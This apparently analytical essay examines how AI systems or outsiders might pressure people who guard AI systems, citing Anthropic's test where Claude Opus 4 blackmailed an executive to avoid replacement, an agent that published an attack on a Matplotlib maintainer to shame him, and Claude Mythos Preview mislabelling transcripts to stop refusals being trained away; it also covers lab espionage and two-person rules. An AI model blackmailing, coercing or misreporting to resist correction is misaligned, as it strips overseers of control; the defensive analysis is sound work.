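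The scenario was contrived. The messages implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him was reachable in time, and the researchers had adjusted the wording to make two Claude models misbehave. Some models may have been playing a part in what looked like a story. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that suspecting a test made the model behave better, although the beliefs a model writes down may not be what drives its actions.

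Later Claude models stopped blackmailing in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. In experiments on an older model, training on examples of an AI only declining to misbehave cut misconduct from 22% to 15%, while training on examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3%. Training on a small set of conversations in which an AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well. Because those conversations looked nothing like the test, this result is better evidence of a general improvement than a perfect score on scenarios similar to the training examples.

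These figures don't measure how often a person would refuse a model's threat, only how often the model makes one, because the executive was fictional and the test ended without his reply. If a real executive would cancel the shutdown half the time, a model that blackmails in 96% of runs would succeed in 48% of them. If he would cancel it one time in 50, the model would succeed in about 2% of runs. The records of spies don't help much in estimating how often a real executive would give in.

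### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In the one documented case outside a laboratory, Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a minor speed improvement proposed by an AI agent. The agent responded in February 2026 with a link to a post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). According to Shambaugh, it was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

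The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. According to its instructions, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down when it was right, but also should not be an asshole. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed it at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%.

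Shambaugh had several advantages that a threatened overseer might lack. He was applying the project's policy, not just his own judgement. The dispute was public, so other people could support him. The agent had also already published its attack, so giving in could not have made everyone forget it. He still lost something, since about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

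The stakes for the project were low too. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, and if they had accepted it, they could have removed it the next day. A guard who gives an AI system access to the internet may not be able to undo the decision.

### Spying at AI companies

Foreign governments have their own reasons to pressure people at AI companies. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to IANS's summary of that report, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the threat came from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and competitors. The Trump administration had meanwhile disbanded a strike force against technology theft.

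The most detailed recent case is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. According to the complaint, on 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Footage showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he wasn't authorized to use it. The company added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar device in a bag with his wallet.

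OpenAI fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him in October. Prosecutors later alleged that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026) and cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He also allegedly photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). A judge first ordered him held as a flight risk, but he was out on bond by late November. His lawyer looks forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

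Even if every allegation is true, the case doesn't show that anyone bribed or threatened Alfozan. He might have volunteered, as about 60% of recent American spies did, or acted out of loyalty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Money played a clearer part in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied files about Google's AI computing systems. According to his indictment, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. But the offer came a few weeks after he began copying, so it can't have been his original motive unless there were earlier talks. A job offer is also much easier to accept without guilt than a cash bribe.

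Recruiters may also use romance. OpenAI's counterintelligence training warns staff about it, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly hired people from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Counterintelligence training could raise the refusal rate, since the Stasi's officers believed that people were better at refusing when they saw the approach coming.

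Like other records of espionage, these cases leave out the people who refused and the people who were never caught. None of the accused employees is known to have acted because someone threatened their family, but a threatened employee would have good reason to keep quiet.

### When one guard is enough

If ten guards each give way 5% of the time and any one of them can open the door, the chance that at least one gives way is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If three guards must all agree to open it, and each gives way 30% of the time, the chance that the door opens is 2.7% (0.3^3). The second group is safer even though each member is six times as likely to give way.

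Both figures assume that the guards decide independently. The last column of the table shows what happens if they instead all give in or all refuse.

| Who can open the door | Each guard gives way | Door opens, independent guards | Door opens, linked guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Three together | 30% | 2.7% | 30% |

Real guards' decisions will be somewhere between fully independent and identical. Suppose an AI system tries to persuade three guards. A quarter of its arguments are so good that each guard gives way 90% of the time, and the rest are weak enough that each gives way 10% of the time. Each guard gives way 30% of the time overall, and all three give way 18% of the time, compared with 2.7% if their decisions were independent. Three engineers with the same training, employer and worries about a competitor may find the same argument convincing. Guards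 from different organisations would be safer, provided the same message can't reach them all.

Using AI systems as some of the guards doesn't solve this. They have no children to threaten, but they can have their own reasons to break a rule. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when told that the opposite label would be used that way. The researchers had picked transcripts that were likely to matter to Claude models. Still, ten copies of the same model may be little better than one guard, because whatever leads one copy to break a rule will probably lead the others to break it too.

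Shutting a system down should need fewer people than releasing it. If any of five overseers can shut it down alone, someone using threats to prevent a shutdown has to stop all five. If each overseer has a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.24%. In Anthropic's scenario, blackmailing a single executive was enough to stop the AI system's replacement. Under this rule, one bribed or mistaken overseer can also switch off a useful system, but the others can usually switch it on again.

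### Whether the system can keep trying

Repeated attempts make a guard more likely to give in at least once, as repeated torture did in Hanoi. Even the three independent guards, who open the door in 2.7% of attempts, would probably open it within 26 attempts. An AI system doesn't get tired or bored, and it can learn from each failure.

An AI system may also have little to lose by threatening its guards. Writing a threat takes almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. A no-negotiation policy therefore can't deter the system unless a failed attempt has consequences.

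Reporting can limit how many times an AI system gets to try to win over its guards. Suppose a guard who refuses reports the attempt half of the time, and the company then shuts the system down. With three guards and a 2.7% chance of success on each try, the system's overall chance of success falls to about 5%, no matter how many times it tries. If only one failed attempt in ten leads to a shutdown, the chance is 22%. Reporting therefore matters about as much as refusing, and it can still help as a fallback rule after one guard has given way.

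The prospect of shutdown might also discourage a system from trying. If half of its failed attempts lead to shutdown, and its present position is worth a tenth of what it would gain from wider access, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 5%. This assumes that the system weighs its choices as a calculating threatener would. The deterrent also fails when the system expects to be shut down whatever it does, as it did in Anthropic's tests. A company that plans to replace a system would do well to remove its email access before announcing the plan by email.

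### Rules for nuclear crews

The American armed forces have long used a two-person rule to keep one corrupt or unstable person from using a nuclear weapon. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launching a Minuteman missile takes two officers, who turn their keys at the same moment at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew elsewhere must also give the command. The crews need codes that come only with a launch order, so a kidnapper who seized both officers' families still couldn't make them launch.

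The forces also screen people through the Personnel Reliability Program, which requires a background investigation, a medical review and an interview. Supervisors keep watching members afterwards, and members have to report their own and their colleagues' problems. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme removed several thousand people a year, roughly 4% of its members, for reasons such as drug use and poor performance. The share of members judged unreliable may have little to do with how many would give in to a threat against a child.

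Screening leaves some risk even when it works well. If ten of 1,000 employees would accept a large bribe, a screen that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would remove eight risky people and about 50 reliable ones. The two risky people who remain could still cause a breach if any employee can grant access alone. Screening is much more useful when combined with a rule that several people must agree to grant access.

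The two-person rule depends on the two people checking each other, but close colleagues may protect each other instead. In 2014, an Air Force investigation into cheating on proficiency tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana implicated about 90 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. Some had cheated, and others had known and said nothing. Nobody had bribed or threatened them. They had passed the screening, but they worked in a place where a perfect score mattered a great deal for promotion.

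AI companies would find parts of this hard to copy. A missile crew works in a locked capsule at fixed times, while an engineer may work from home and use the guarded system all day. An AI system can also talk to its guards, which a missile can't. A company that wanted the benefit of the two-person rule would have to prevent the system from influencing each guard separately, for example by letting both guards read every message it sends to either.

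### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights. Several, including bribery and extortion, work through employees. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the weights back. The report recommends keeping all copies in a few well-controlled places, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. It also describes five levels of security. The third is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth to stop the most capable governments when they make the theft a top priority. Reaching the fifth would probably require government help.

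Giving fewer people access makes it less likely that someone will give in. If each person has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 10% with ten. A smaller group is also easier to protect, since a company can afford guards, secure housing and legal help for ten families but probably not for 200. But a small group is more valuable to a kidnapper who learns its members' names.

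Limiting how much data can leave the secure servers is useful because model weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the servers can send out ten gigabytes a day, copying the model takes 100 days. A bribed employee with a 2% daily chance of being discovered would have a 13% chance of finishing undetected (0.98^100), and a kidnapper coercing an employee would have to hold a hostage for more than three months.

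The same limit doesn't protect secrets that people discuss aloud, which a recorder behind a television would pick up. It also doesn't slow down an overseer who can widen a system's access with one command. For that command, the company has to add the delay itself, as banks did with time locks, and let someone the threatener can't reach cancel the command before it takes effect.
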